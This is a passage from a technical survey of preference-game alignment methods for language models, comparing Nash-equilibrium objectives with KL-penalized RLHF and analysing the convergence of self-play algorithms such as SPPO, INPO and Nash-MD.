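A player who could choose a number directly would always choose 9, but one who can choose only a die has to randomize, because each die loses to another. If the higher number always wins, the equilibrium gives each die a probability of 1/3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives the first two dice about 48% each and the third about 4%.

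All three dice have an average of 5, so they have the same expected reward if rewards equal the numbers. But when the higher number always wins, we can learn only the order of the rewards from comparisons, as in Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues. This order determines the game's equilibrium, but any of the dice could have the highest expected reward. Raising the reward for 9 enough makes the first die the best. Giving 6 to 9 a reward near 1 and the lower numbers a reward near 0 favours the second, and giving 1 and 2 a very low reward favours the third.

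Giving both players the same luck, for example by testing two agents on the same simulated user, can strengthen the cycle rather than remove it. If both dice always show their lowest, middle or highest number together, each die beats the next with probability 2/3. Munos and colleagues use the same nine numbers, matched in this way, as the scores that three judges give to three responses.

### Single responses, conversations and agents

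Writing a single response meets the condition on transitions. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, and Lang and colleagues both treat each token as an action. The next situation is the text so far plus the new token, so nothing outside the model affects the result. The same is true of a model that reasons in several steps before it answers. The model may sample tokens at random, but this randomness is part of the policy, and training can remove it.

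This assumes that judges assess the text itself. If they judged the student's email about the late assignment by the professor's reply, the result would depend partly on the professor's mood, and a risky email could have a higher expected reward than a safe one but win fewer comparisons. Judges who read only the emails must estimate their likely effects, so in a sense they compare the range of possible outcomes for each email rather than a single outcome.

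Conversations and agents usually fail the condition. Wu and colleagues note that the transition from one turn to the next may be deterministic or random, since it depends on what the user writes. Lang and colleagues include agents that call external software services and cannot control the results. When the condition fails, the game and reward maximization may lead to different policies, even if a reward perfectly explains how judges compare finished conversations.

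Multi-turn methods also differ in what judges compare. Lang and colleagues use one comparison between complete conversations. Wu and colleagues add up comparisons made after every turn, and the equilibrium of the resulting game can fail to maximize reward even when transitions are deterministic. The table of three models shows an example if its columns are read as turns and its rows as the only three conversations a player can produce. Each entry is then the reward of the conversation so far. Every turn follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the three conversations beat one another in a cycle, each winning an average of 59% of the turns against the next. The equilibrium does maximize reward if one conversation is best at every turn, or if judges compare only the final results.

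Wu and colleagues argue that comparing every turn gives the model more information about which steps were right, and that good early turns deserve extra credit. Lang and colleagues object that the value of a turn often depends on what follows. A chatbot that asks for more details may seem less helpful than one that answers at once, until the judge sees the better answer that the question led to. The objection is convincing for tasks with a clear end result. Feedback on each turn is easier to defend in mathematical reasoning, where a judge can often check a step on its own.

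Lang and colleagues also tested their method on a task where a reward was available. In a simulated car sale, a language model played the dealer and tried to get the highest price. Training on preferences alone gave results comparable to training directly on the reward. The conflict between the two goals was therefore small here, perhaps because a better sales strategy raises the chance of reaching any given price. A harder test would be a task where the strategy with the highest average reward carries a small risk of a very bad outcome.

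## What a KL penalty or a different payoff changes

Developers usually penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy μ, the model it started from. The penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single response, but it also means that RLHF and the preference game usually end at different policies, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and players may use any policy. They differ because RLHF weighs the penalty against rewards, while the game weighs it against win probabilities. A different payoff can remove this difference, but no smooth payoff can spread probability in proportion to e^r without the penalty.

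### The two penalized solutions

The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

which is zero when π equals μ and infinite if π ever gives a response that μ never gives. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set the two objectives side by side. For a single prompt, penalized RLHF chooses π to maximize

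Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, μ).

In the penalized game, the first player receives

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ),

and the second player receives one minus this amount, so the game is still symmetric and constant-sum. The positive numbers β and τ set the strength of the penalties.

To solve the RLHF problem, define the policy

π_β(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π, π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_β. So π_β is the only solution.

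A player in the game faces the same kind of problem once the opponent's policy π' is fixed, with the win probability P(y ≻ π') as the reward of y. The best reply is therefore proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). If both players use the same policy π* at equilibrium, it must be the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Here π* appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't give the policy directly, and a developer needs an algorithm to find it.

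Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Each player's payoff is concave in its own policy, so a standard minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. For uniqueness they use a general theorem about concave games, but a short calculation is enough. Suppose π and π' form an equilibrium. Each is the best reply to the other, so taking logarithms and subtracting gives

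τ (log π(y) − log π'(y)) = P(y ≻ π') − P(y ≻ π) + constant.

Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π'(y) and summing over all responses turns the left side into τ(KL(π, π') + KL(π', π)). The right side becomes P(π ≻ π') + P(π' ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π) − P(π' ≻ π'), which is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. A KL divergence is never negative, so both are zero and the two players use the same policy. The same calculation shows that any two solutions of the equation for π* are equal.

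This argument does not require preferences to be transitive, so the equilibrium is unique even when they form a cycle. It is also unique when responses tie, and both penalized methods then divide probability between equally good paraphrases in proportion to their probabilities under μ.

### Bounded win probabilities and unbounded rewards

The ratio of two responses' probabilities shows how far each method can move from the reference policy. In RLHF,

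π(a)/π(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β),

and in the game,

π*(a)/π*(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) × exp((P(a ≻ π*) − P(b ≻ π*))/τ).

Two win probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the game can multiply the reference odds by at most e^(1/τ), which is about 7.4 when τ = 0.5. In RLHF, the multiplier has no upper limit, because the reward difference grows without bound as judges come closer to unanimity.

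With only two responses the limit is tighter. The gap between their win probabilities is P(a ≻ b) − 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so it can't exceed 1/2. For example, if judges prefer a to b 90% of the time, a's win probability exceeds b's by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 against an opponent who gives a, and by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 against one who gives b. The table shows how often each method gives a when μ gives both responses equally often.

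| P(a ≻ b) | RLHF, β = 0.5 | Game, τ = 0.5 | Game, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 52.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.60 | 69.2% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.90 | 98.8% | 69.0% | 99.97% |
| 0.99 | 99.99% | 72.7% | 99.99% |

In the row for 0.90, the reward difference is log 9, so RLHF with β = 0.5 makes the odds 9² = 81 to 1. The game with τ = 0.5 makes them only e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1. Even if every judge preferred a, the game would produce a only 73.1% of the time. Reducing τ to 0.05 raises the exponent in the row for 0.90 from 0.8 to 8, so the equilibrium nearly collapses onto a.

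Pásztor and colleagues write that methods of this kind typically produce mixed policies unless one response is overwhelmingly preferred. That describes the penalized game well, but in the unpenalized game any majority is enough to produce a pure policy. The penalty also smooths the jump in the equilibrium when a small majority changes sides. With τ = 0.05, a shift in opinion from 51:49 to 49:51 moves the equilibrium only from 55:45 to 45:55.

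A similar argument limits the distance from μ for any number of responses. At equilibrium the two penalties cancel and each player receives 1/2. A player who switched to μ would receive P(μ ≻ π*) + τ KL(π*, μ), and this cannot exceed 1/2. Rearranging gives

τ KL(π*, μ) ≤ P(π* ≻ μ) − 1/2.

The equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy therefore exceeds 1/2 by at least τ times the distance between the two policies. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the distance is at most 1/(2τ), which is 10 when τ = 0.05.

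### Matching one method to the other

With two responses, a developer can make the methods agree by rescaling the penalty. Both formulas give the same odds if

β/τ = (r(a) − r(b)) / (P(a ≻ b) − 1/2).

For P(a ≻ b) = 0.9, the ratio is (log 9)/0.4 ≈ 5.5, so the game with τ = 0.5 gives the same policy as RLHF with β ≈ 2.75. But the ratio grows with the size of the majority, from about 4.0 at 51% to 9.4 at 99%. A developer normally sets one penalty for all prompts, and with these same values of β and τ, RLHF would give a response with 99% support about 84% of the time, compared with 73% in the game.

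With three responses, rescaling usually fails even on a single prompt. In the first late-assignment example, the full apology a, the bare apology b and the excuse c have equally spaced rewards. With a uniform μ, RLHF therefore makes the odds of a over b equal to the odds of b over c for every β. In the game, a's win probability exceeds b's by 0.25 − 0.10π*(c), and b's exceeds c's by 0.25 − 0.10π*(a). These gaps are equal only if π* gives a and c equally often, but π* always gives a more often because a wins more often than c.

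| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, τ = 0.1 | 90.9% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| RLHF, β = 0.46 | 90.9% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.998% | 0.002% | below 0.001% |

With β = 0.46, RLHF gives a as often as the game does, but it gives c, the excuse, only half as often. The equilibrium opponent nearly always gives a, which b beats 25% of the time and c beats 10% of the time. Since both usually lose, the game separates b and c less than their rewards do.

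Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward has a higher win probability against every opponent, so both methods still raise its odds relative to a response with a lower reward. This can fail when the best response is not dominant. In the example with a conversation A, a good email B and a misspelt email C, B has a higher win probability than A against any policy that gives C more than 2/7 of the time. Suppose μ gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. The penalized equilibrium then gives B more often than A whenever τ is above about 0.12, although A is the Condorcet winner. This happens because a strong penalty keeps the opponent close to μ, which mostly gives C, and B does best against C.

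### What happens as the penalty vanishes

Both solutions approach the reward maximizer y* as their penalty coefficients, β in RLHF and τ in the game, shrink to zero, provided that μ gives y* positive probability. In RLHF, the exponent (r(y*) − r(y))/β grows without limit for every other response y, so the odds of y* over y do too. In the game, under the Bradley–Terry model, y* beats every opponent more often than y does, by at least some fixed margin. Dividing that margin by a shrinking τ makes the odds of y* over y grow without limit here as well.

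A Condorcet winner y* is enough for the game's limit, even if it is not dominant. Suppose it beats every other response by a margin of at least m above 1/2. The penalized equilibrium policy must receive at least 1/2 against an opponent who always gives y*, and that opponent's penalty is τ log(1/μ(y*)). Working this through gives

1 − π*(y*) ≤ τ log(1/μ(y*)) / m.

The right side goes to zero with τ, but it goes more slowly when μ rarely gives y* or when the margin is small.

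A language model gives every response positive probability, but the probability of a particular response can be tiny. Suppose response a has one chance in a million under μ, response b has the remaining probability, and judges prefer a to b 90% of the time. Response a gets more than half the probability under RLHF only when β is below about 0.16, and in the game only when τ is below about 0.03. If μ gives y* zero probability, neither method can produce it under any positive penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both methods then approach the best response that μ can produce as the penalty shrinks.

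### The log-odds payoff

A developer can also remove the difference between the methods by changing the game's payoff. In general, the payoff for y against y' can be written as Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for some function Ψ. The ordinary game uses Ψ(t) = t. If Ψ is instead the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), it inverts the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, so the payoff under that model is r(y) − r(y').

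With penalties of strength β, the first player then receives

[Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, μ)] − [Σ π'(y) r(y) − β KL(π', μ)].

The first bracket depends only on π and the second only on π', so each player solves the penalized RLHF problem regardless of what the other does. The equilibrium is therefore the RLHF policy for every μ and every β, with no rescaling. Ye, Xiong and colleagues use this payoff and point out the separation in *A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Their method doesn't require a reward function to exist, but it reduces to reward maximization when one does.

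The log-odds payoff also removes the conflicts that restricted policies and random outcomes caused. In the earlier example, a 0.3 chance of a reward of 10 won only 48.8% of comparisons against a certain reward of 1, so the certain reward won the game. With the log-odds payoff, the gamble wins because its average log-odds against the certain reward is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × (−1) = 2, the difference between the expected rewards of 3 and 1. The developer has to take the log-odds for each pair of outcomes before averaging, because the log-odds of the overall 48.8% is slightly negative and would still favour the certain reward.

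This exact agreement depends on the logistic link. Under Thurstone's model, the log-odds would not be a difference in rewards, and the developer would need the inverse of the normal link instead.

The log-odds payoff is also harder to estimate. If a judge's verdict counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its average is the preference probability, so a developer can train on the ordinary payoff directly from verdicts. The log-odds of a single verdict is infinite, so the developer first needs a model that estimates probabilities. Converting those estimates to log-odds magnifies their errors on lopsided pairs, as also happens with a fitted reward. Ye and colleagues assume that the log-odds stay within a known bound, which rules out unanimous preferences.

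### A fixed opponent

The function Ψ comes from work on training without a game. Shi and colleagues credit it to Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), whose *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* introduced an objective called ΨPO. It maximizes the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) minus a KL penalty, with y' drawn from a fixed policy ν. Since the opponent never changes, the solution has the same form as in RLHF:

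π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(A(y)/τ),

where A(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over the responses of ν. With the log-odds and Bradley–Terry preferences, A(y) is r(y) minus a constant, and the solution is again the penalized RLHF policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward, has the same solution and is also a special case.

According to Shi and colleagues, Azar and colleagues argued that RLHF and DPO are prone to overfitting, and chose Ψ(t) = t to avoid it. In the two-response example, if the dataset contains only one comparison of a and b, the observed preference is 0 or 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so no finite penalty can keep the policy near μ. With Ψ(t) = t, τ = 0.5 and a uniform μ, the same comparison raises the preferred response's probability from 50% to only 73.1%.

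Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), therefore uses the game's bounded payoff but with a fixed opponent. With two responses, fixing the opponent makes no difference, because the gap in win probabilities is the same against every opponent. With the three late-assignment responses, a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, a fixed uniform opponent gives probabilities of 88.7%, 10.2% and 1.2% for a, b and c. The game's equilibrium gives 90.9%, 7.6% and 1.5%.

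### Which payoffs still select the Condorcet winner

A developer could try to avoid the collapse by changing Ψ instead of adding a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues study which choices of Ψ would work, using the game with payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) and no KL term. This game need not be symmetric, so they consider only the first player's equilibrium strategy. They assume finitely many responses and no ties.

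Their first theorem covers preferences with a Condorcet winner. The first player's only equilibrium policy is to give the winner, for every such preference table, if and only if

- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The condition is sufficient for much the same reason as in the ordinary game. The first player can guarantee at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving the winner. If the first player's policy sometimes gives another response, the second player can hold the first player's payoff below Ψ(1/2). To show that the condition is also necessary, Shi and colleagues use games with only two responses. If Ψ breaks the condition for a majority of some size, the two-response game with that majority is a counterexample.

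The condition is weak enough that Ψ need not be increasing. A win with 60% support could have a higher payoff than one with 90%, and every majority win could even have the same payoff as a tie, as long as losses have a lower one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with no ties, the highest-reward response is always the Condorcet winner, so it is the equilibrium for every payoff of this kind.

The choice of Ψ matters more when there is no Condorcet winner. For functions continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that the equilibrium stays within the top group of responses for every preference table exactly when Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) below 1/2 and

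Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

This condition makes the game equivalent to a symmetric one. The ordinary payoff and the log-odds both satisfy it, but they can lead to different mixtures. In the first section's cycle with majorities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the equilibrium under the ordinary payoff gives the three responses 33.3%, 50.0% and 16.7% of the time, while the equilibrium under log-odds gives them 32.1%, 52.5% and 15.4% of the time.

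Developers can also use the equation to check preference models. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not guarantee that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add to 1. A developer can fix this by querying the model in both orders and averaging the first answer with one minus the second.

Changing the order of play does not prevent the collapse to y* either. Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower sees it before replying. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Follower's best reply to any response is y*, so without penalties the Leader does best by giving y* too.

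### Why no smooth payoff matches a target policy

To avoid the collapse, Ψ has to break the condition in the first theorem. With two responses, Ψ(t) = (1 − t)(t − 1/2)² avoids the collapse, but it does so by giving a higher payoff to the response that judges like less. If judges prefer a to b 90% of the time, a player receives 0.016 for giving a against b and 0.144 for giving b against a. Two identical responses give a payoff of 0. The first player's equilibrium policy gives a exactly 90% of the time, so it is the preference-matching policy, proportional to e^r.

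It also stops working when there are more responses. For the three late-assignment responses, preference matching requires probabilities of 69.2%, 23.1% and 7.7%, but this payoff gives 79.5%, 14.9% and 5.6%.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other smooth Ψ succeeds in general. Their theorem covers any target policy π that gives every response positive probability, and makes three assumptions about the payoffs:

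- The payoff for two different responses y and y' is a smooth function f of the ratio π(y)/π(y').
- The payoff when both players give the same response is a constant C.
- Neither f nor C depends on the target policy or on the number of responses n.

Under these assumptions, no choice of f and C makes every target policy the unique equilibrium policy of its game. The theorem applies to Bradley–Terry preferences because the preference-matching policy has π(y)/π(y') = e^(r(y) − r(y')). The preference probability therefore depends only on this ratio, and so does any function of that probability.

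The proof starts from uniqueness, which requires the target policy to earn the same payoff against every response the opponent might give. With at least five responses, one can move a little probability between two of them and compare the payoffs against two others. This restricts f to the form

f(x) = C₂/x + C₃.

The printed proof derives this form by taking a limit as x approaches 0. That limit need not exist, so the proof omits a possible extra term, a log x. The theorem still holds, because this term adds −a log π(y') to the target's payoff against y', and the payoff can then be equal against every response only if a = 0. The omitted term is the log-odds payoff, which leads to collapse when there is no penalty.

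This leaves the condition C₃ = C + (n − 1)C₂. None of these constants may depend on n, so C₂ must be zero. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium policy and the equilibrium is not unique.

Matching becomes possible if the payoffs may depend on n. One design from Shi and colleagues sets the payoff to −π(y')/π(y) for different responses and n − 1 when both players give the same one. For a language model, n is enormous and unknown, and a wrong value changes the policy. With two responses and a preference of 90%, setting n to 3 by mistake lowers a's probability from 90% to about 84%. The design also gives a response compared with itself a different payoff from two different but equally good responses. The preference probability is 1/2 in both cases, so no function of it alone can produce these payoffs, even if the developer knows n.

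Shi and colleagues leave open whether a Ψ that is continuous but not smooth could match a target policy, and what penalties would make possible. The second question has a partial answer under the Bradley–Terry model. With the log-odds payoff, the penalized equilibrium is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/β), so with β = 1 and a uniform μ it is exactly the preference-matching policy. The developer does not need to know n, because a KL penalty towards a uniform policy is the same as an entropy bonus, up to a constant.

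A uniform reference policy is reasonable for a short list of sensible answers but risky for free text. If one good answer has reward 0 and a million meaningless strings each have reward −10, the matching policy gives the good answer only about 2% of the time. A pretrained reference policy avoids this by giving such strings very low probability, but the result then depends on the pretrained model's probabilities as well as the judges' preferences.

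## What self-play algorithms converge to

Most methods search for the equilibrium of the preference game by self-play, in which the current policy generates responses, judges or a preference model compare them, and training raises the probability of the responses that win more often. If a strictly increasing link turns rewards into preference probabilities, the simplest such method converges to the highest-reward response y* against almost any opponent. If no such reward exists, the result can depend on the opponent and the details of the update.

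### The basic update

Start with a policy π₀ that gives every response positive probability. At each step, set

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)),

where η is a positive step size. This rule is known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. Swamy and colleagues call their method SPO, for self-play preference optimization, and it reduces to this rule when a model gives one response to each prompt.

Dividing the formula for y* by the formula for another response y gives

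πₜ₊₁(y*)/πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y*)/πₜ(y) × exp(η [P(y* ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ)]).

By the dominance proof, y* wins more often than y against every opposing response. Let δ be the smallest of these advantages. The bracket is then always at least δ, so each step multiplies the odds of y* over y by at least e^(ηδ). The probability of y* therefore approaches 1, and the current policy converges without averaging. This holds for every step size η, because a larger η only makes the odds grow faster.

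The next table shows the update applied to the worked example from Munos and colleagues, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. The starting policy is uniform and η = 1.

| Step | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.417 | 0.312 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.504 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 0.591 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.744 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.941 | 0.044 |

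In the first step, the win probabilities against the uniform policy are 0.311, 0.739 and 0.449. Their exponentials are 1.365, 2.095 and 1.568, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row.

Convergence is slow when the best two responses are close. With two responses, equal starting probabilities and η = 1, a response that 90% of judges prefer reaches a probability of 99% in 12 steps, while one that 51% prefer takes about 460 steps.

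If two responses tie for the highest reward, they always have the same win probability, so the algorithm never changes the ratio of their probabilities. The limit therefore splits its probability between them in the same proportions as π₀, although any other split would also be an equilibrium of the game.

The update also raises the odds of every higher-reward response over every lower-reward one. The new policy is therefore more likely than the old one to reach any given level of reward, so it has a higher expected reward and wins more often against every opponent. If training stops early, the latest policy still beats all the earlier ones.

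### Why the opponent does not matter

The proof works for any opponent, not only the current policy. If each step uses the win probabilities against another policy νₜ, the bracket is still at least δ, so the limit is still y*. The opponent could be a fixed model, a mixture of past versions or a different policy at every step.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made a similar observation about agents that play games such as chess and Go. They call a game transitive if its payoff is the difference between the ratings of agents v and w, f(v) − f(w). A player cannot affect the opponent's rating, so the same agent is best against everyone. They call a game monotonic if its payoff is an increasing function of that difference. Their example is the Elo rating system used in chess, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

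When the agents are single responses, the preference game under Bradley–Terry is monotonic, and it is transitive if the payoff is the log-odds of winning. This classification need not hold for whole policies, because the win probability between two randomizing policies is generally not a function of a difference in ratings. If a developer can train only a restricted set of policies, the best one can still depend on the opponent, as in the earlier examples with random outcomes.

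The opponent affects the speed of training. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a much weaker opponent gives almost no learning signal, because the agent already wins nearly every time. For example, responses with rewards of 4 and 5 win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time against an opponent with reward 0. Against an opponent with reward 4, they win 50% and 73.1% of the time, so the difference is about 20 times larger. When preferences come from a reward, the main advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves along with the policy, so comparisons stay informative.

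Trajectories from recent versions of the policy are nearly as useful for comparison as those from the current one. In their control experiments, which have no prompts, Swamy and colleagues compare each new trajectory with a queue of typically 10 to 100 recent ones. Because the highest-reward response is dominant, such shortcuts do not change the limit of the exact update.

### When the winner is not dominant

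Suppose now that y* is only a Condorcet winner and that it beats every other response by a margin of at least m above 1/2. As the step size shrinks, the path of the update approaches the solution of a differential equation in which the probability p of y* grows at the rate

p [P(y* ≻ π) − 1/2] ≥ m p (1 − p).

The log-odds of y* against all other responses together therefore grow at a rate of at least m, and p approaches 1. A bound on the higher-order terms of the exponential shows that p also rises at every step of finite size if η is at most m.

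At first, however, another response can gain probability faster. In the earlier example of the conversation A, the good email B and the misspelt email C, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 65% and B to C 90%. The table shows self-play with η = 1, starting from a policy that gives C 80% of the time.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 17.4% | 35.1% | 47.5% |
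| 10 | 26.7% | 58.0% | 15.3% |
| 13 | 33.1% | 60.4% | 6.5% |
| 20 | 50.1% | 49.1% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |

The odds of B over A rise for the first eight steps, until C's share falls below 2/7 and B is no longer the better reply. A overtakes B only at step 20. A developer who stopped after ten steps would have a model that mostly gives B, which loses to A.

Evaluating against the starting model would also be misleading. The trained policy's win rate against it climbs to about 73% at step 15 and then falls towards 63%, even though the policy is approaching the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues note that self-play relies on the assumption that an improvement against the current opponent is also an improvement against all earlier ones. This is always true with a strictly increasing link on rewards, but not here.

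The choice of opponent now also affects the limit. The update converges to B if the opponent stays fixed at either the starting policy or the uniform policy. Training against past versions avoids this if their average keeps changing. In fictitious play, an older method, each new policy is the best reply to the average of all previous ones. When the first policy is C, the best reply is B for the next three rounds, which lowers C's share of the average to 1/4, and A in every round after that.

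Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins and losses cancel on average. For the log-odds in this example, with equal weight on the three responses, the transitive part gives ratings of 0.34 to A, 0.60 to B and −0.94 to C. The cyclic part adds 0.66 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The transitive part alone would select B, but adding the cyclic part makes A the Condorcet winner. Self-play can still converge to a single response when the game has a cyclic part.

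### Circling in rock–paper–scissors

When the responses form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, the current policy may never converge. Suppose the policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins 62.5% of the time against it, counting ties as half a win, so paper gains probability. Once paper is common, scissors gains probability, and then rock does.

A short calculation shows that the policy does not drift towards the centre. Let π* be the even mixture, which wins exactly half the time against every opponent. Substituting the update into the definition of the KL divergence gives

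KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = log Σ πₜ(y) exp(η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2]).

A policy ties against itself, so the average of the bracket under πₜ is zero. The exponential function is convex, so the average of the exponentials is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least zero. The distance from the equilibrium therefore never falls. With very small steps, this distance stays constant and the policy circles the equilibrium, while larger steps move the policy farther away.

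The average of the policies still converges, which is the main theorem of Swamy and colleagues. They use the idea of regret, which is how much more the best single response would have won, in total, against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play the policy scores exactly 1/2 at every step. If the total regret after T steps is R, then the average policy π̄ satisfies, for every response y,

P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + R/T.

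Its duality gap, the measure of distance from equilibrium used earlier, is therefore at most 2R/T. The theorem applies to any update whose average regret goes to zero. For multiplicative weights with n responses and a suitable step size, the standard regret bound implies that the gap is at most √(2 log n / T), which is about 0.05 for three responses and 1,000 steps.

To use the average policy, a developer must store many versions of the model or train a new one to imitate their mixture. If preferences come from a reward, averaging also makes the result worse. In the worked example above, the average of the first ten policies gives y₂ only 67% of the time, while the policy after step 10 gives it 94%. Because the average includes the early policies' mistakes, its duality gap shrinks only as 1/T, while the current policy's gap shrinks geometrically.

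Swamy and colleagues prove nearly the same 1/T rate for the average policy without assuming a reward. The simplest form of their result requires one option to beat every other by more than some margin Δ, and all other pairs to have margins of at most Δ. The first late-assignment table narrowly fails this condition because a beats b by the same margin as b beats c. The dominance argument still gives the 1/T rate for that table.

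### Methods without a penalty

SPPO, another method called self-play preference optimization, adapts the basic update to language models. As *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes it, SPPO's algorithm samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy, estimates each one's win rate against that policy, and trains the next policy to make

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) close to η (P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2)

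by minimizing the squared difference. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability. This slightly simplifies the exact rule, which also needs a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the first step of the worked example, SPPO's target probabilities would add up to 1.016, so the simplification costs little.

This loss has no reference policy, so SPPO targets the unpenalized game, and under Bradley–Terry the exact update leads to y*. *RSPO* (2025), which adds a penalty to SPPO, objects that in practice, many iterations may take the policy far from the starting model, to responses on which the preference model is unreliable. The apparent best response may then be one whose win rate the preference model has overestimated.

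Stopping early provides some protection. If self-play starts from μ, the exact policy after t steps is

πₜ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(ηt P(y ≻ π̄)),

where π̄ is the average of the policies played so far. This is the best reply to π̄ under a KL penalty of strength 1/(ηt). Ten steps with η = 1 thus impose the same restraint as a penalty of 0.1 against that opponent. Developers often run only a few iterations, so even a method without a penalty may end far from collapse.

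Optimistic multiplicative weights changes the update so that the last policy can converge without a penalty, even in some games with cycles. To counteract the circling, each step first looks ahead by making a provisional update, using the win probabilities against the previous provisional policy. It then returns to its starting policy and makes the real update, using the win probabilities against the new provisional policy.

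*Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proves that the last policy converges with a constant step size if the game has a unique equilibrium. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020) proves that this convergence is geometric, which this literature calls linear, for step sizes of at most 1/8. Both results cover Bradley–Terry preferences with a single highest-reward response.

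In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace uniqueness with the assumption that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The last policy then converges geometrically after an initial period, at a guaranteed rate that depends on the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Under Bradley–Terry, this assumption, which they call natural, holds only if all rewards are equal, because an equilibrium policy gives only responses with the highest reward. It is also implausible for language models in general, because it requires even a meaningless string to win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy.

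Neither assumption covers the case where two responses tie for best and others are worse, but the odds argument does. The real move still multiplies the odds of y* over any lower-reward response by at least e^(ηδ). Optimistic updates therefore converge under any strictly increasing link, and the basic update does too. Optimism is useful when preferences may form cycles.

### Methods with a penalty

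A KL penalty of strength τ changes the basic update to

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ)).

Each step pulls the policy part of the way back to μ before adding the new evidence. Let Dₜ be the log-odds of y* over y under πₜ minus the same log-odds under μ, and let gₜ be the advantage of y* in win probability. Then

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − ητ) Dₜ + η gₜ.

Without the penalty, D grows forever because every advantage adds to the total. The penalty makes old gains fade, so if the advantage settles at g, D settles at g/τ, its value at the penalized equilibrium.

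Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) uses this update but replaces the win probabilities, which require substantial resources to estimate, with a loss that needs only the winner and loser of each sampled pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that minimizing this loss with unlimited data gives the next policy exactly. *COMAL* (2024) likewise treats each such minimization as one step of mirror descent, the family of methods these updates belong to.

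Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy in the penalized game shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, assuming a bound on how far the log-probability of any response can move from its value under μ. But INPO outputs the last policy, not the average, and their main experiments trained for only three iterations, so the theorem supports the general approach more than the final model.

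Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, has a guarantee for the last policy. It makes one change: the opponent is a mixture of πₜ and μ, with probabilities proportional to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ). If the step size at step t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium after T steps is at most

8 / (τ² (T + 1)).

The steps have to shrink because the mixture is not quite the current policy. With a fixed η, the bound levels off at 2η/τ instead of reaching zero. For τ = 0.05, the formula guarantees a divergence of 0.1 only after about 32,000 steps. The formula does not depend on the smallest probability under μ, which is tiny for a language model. Munos and colleagues note that the known rate for the method in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, which plays against the current policy, does depend on it.

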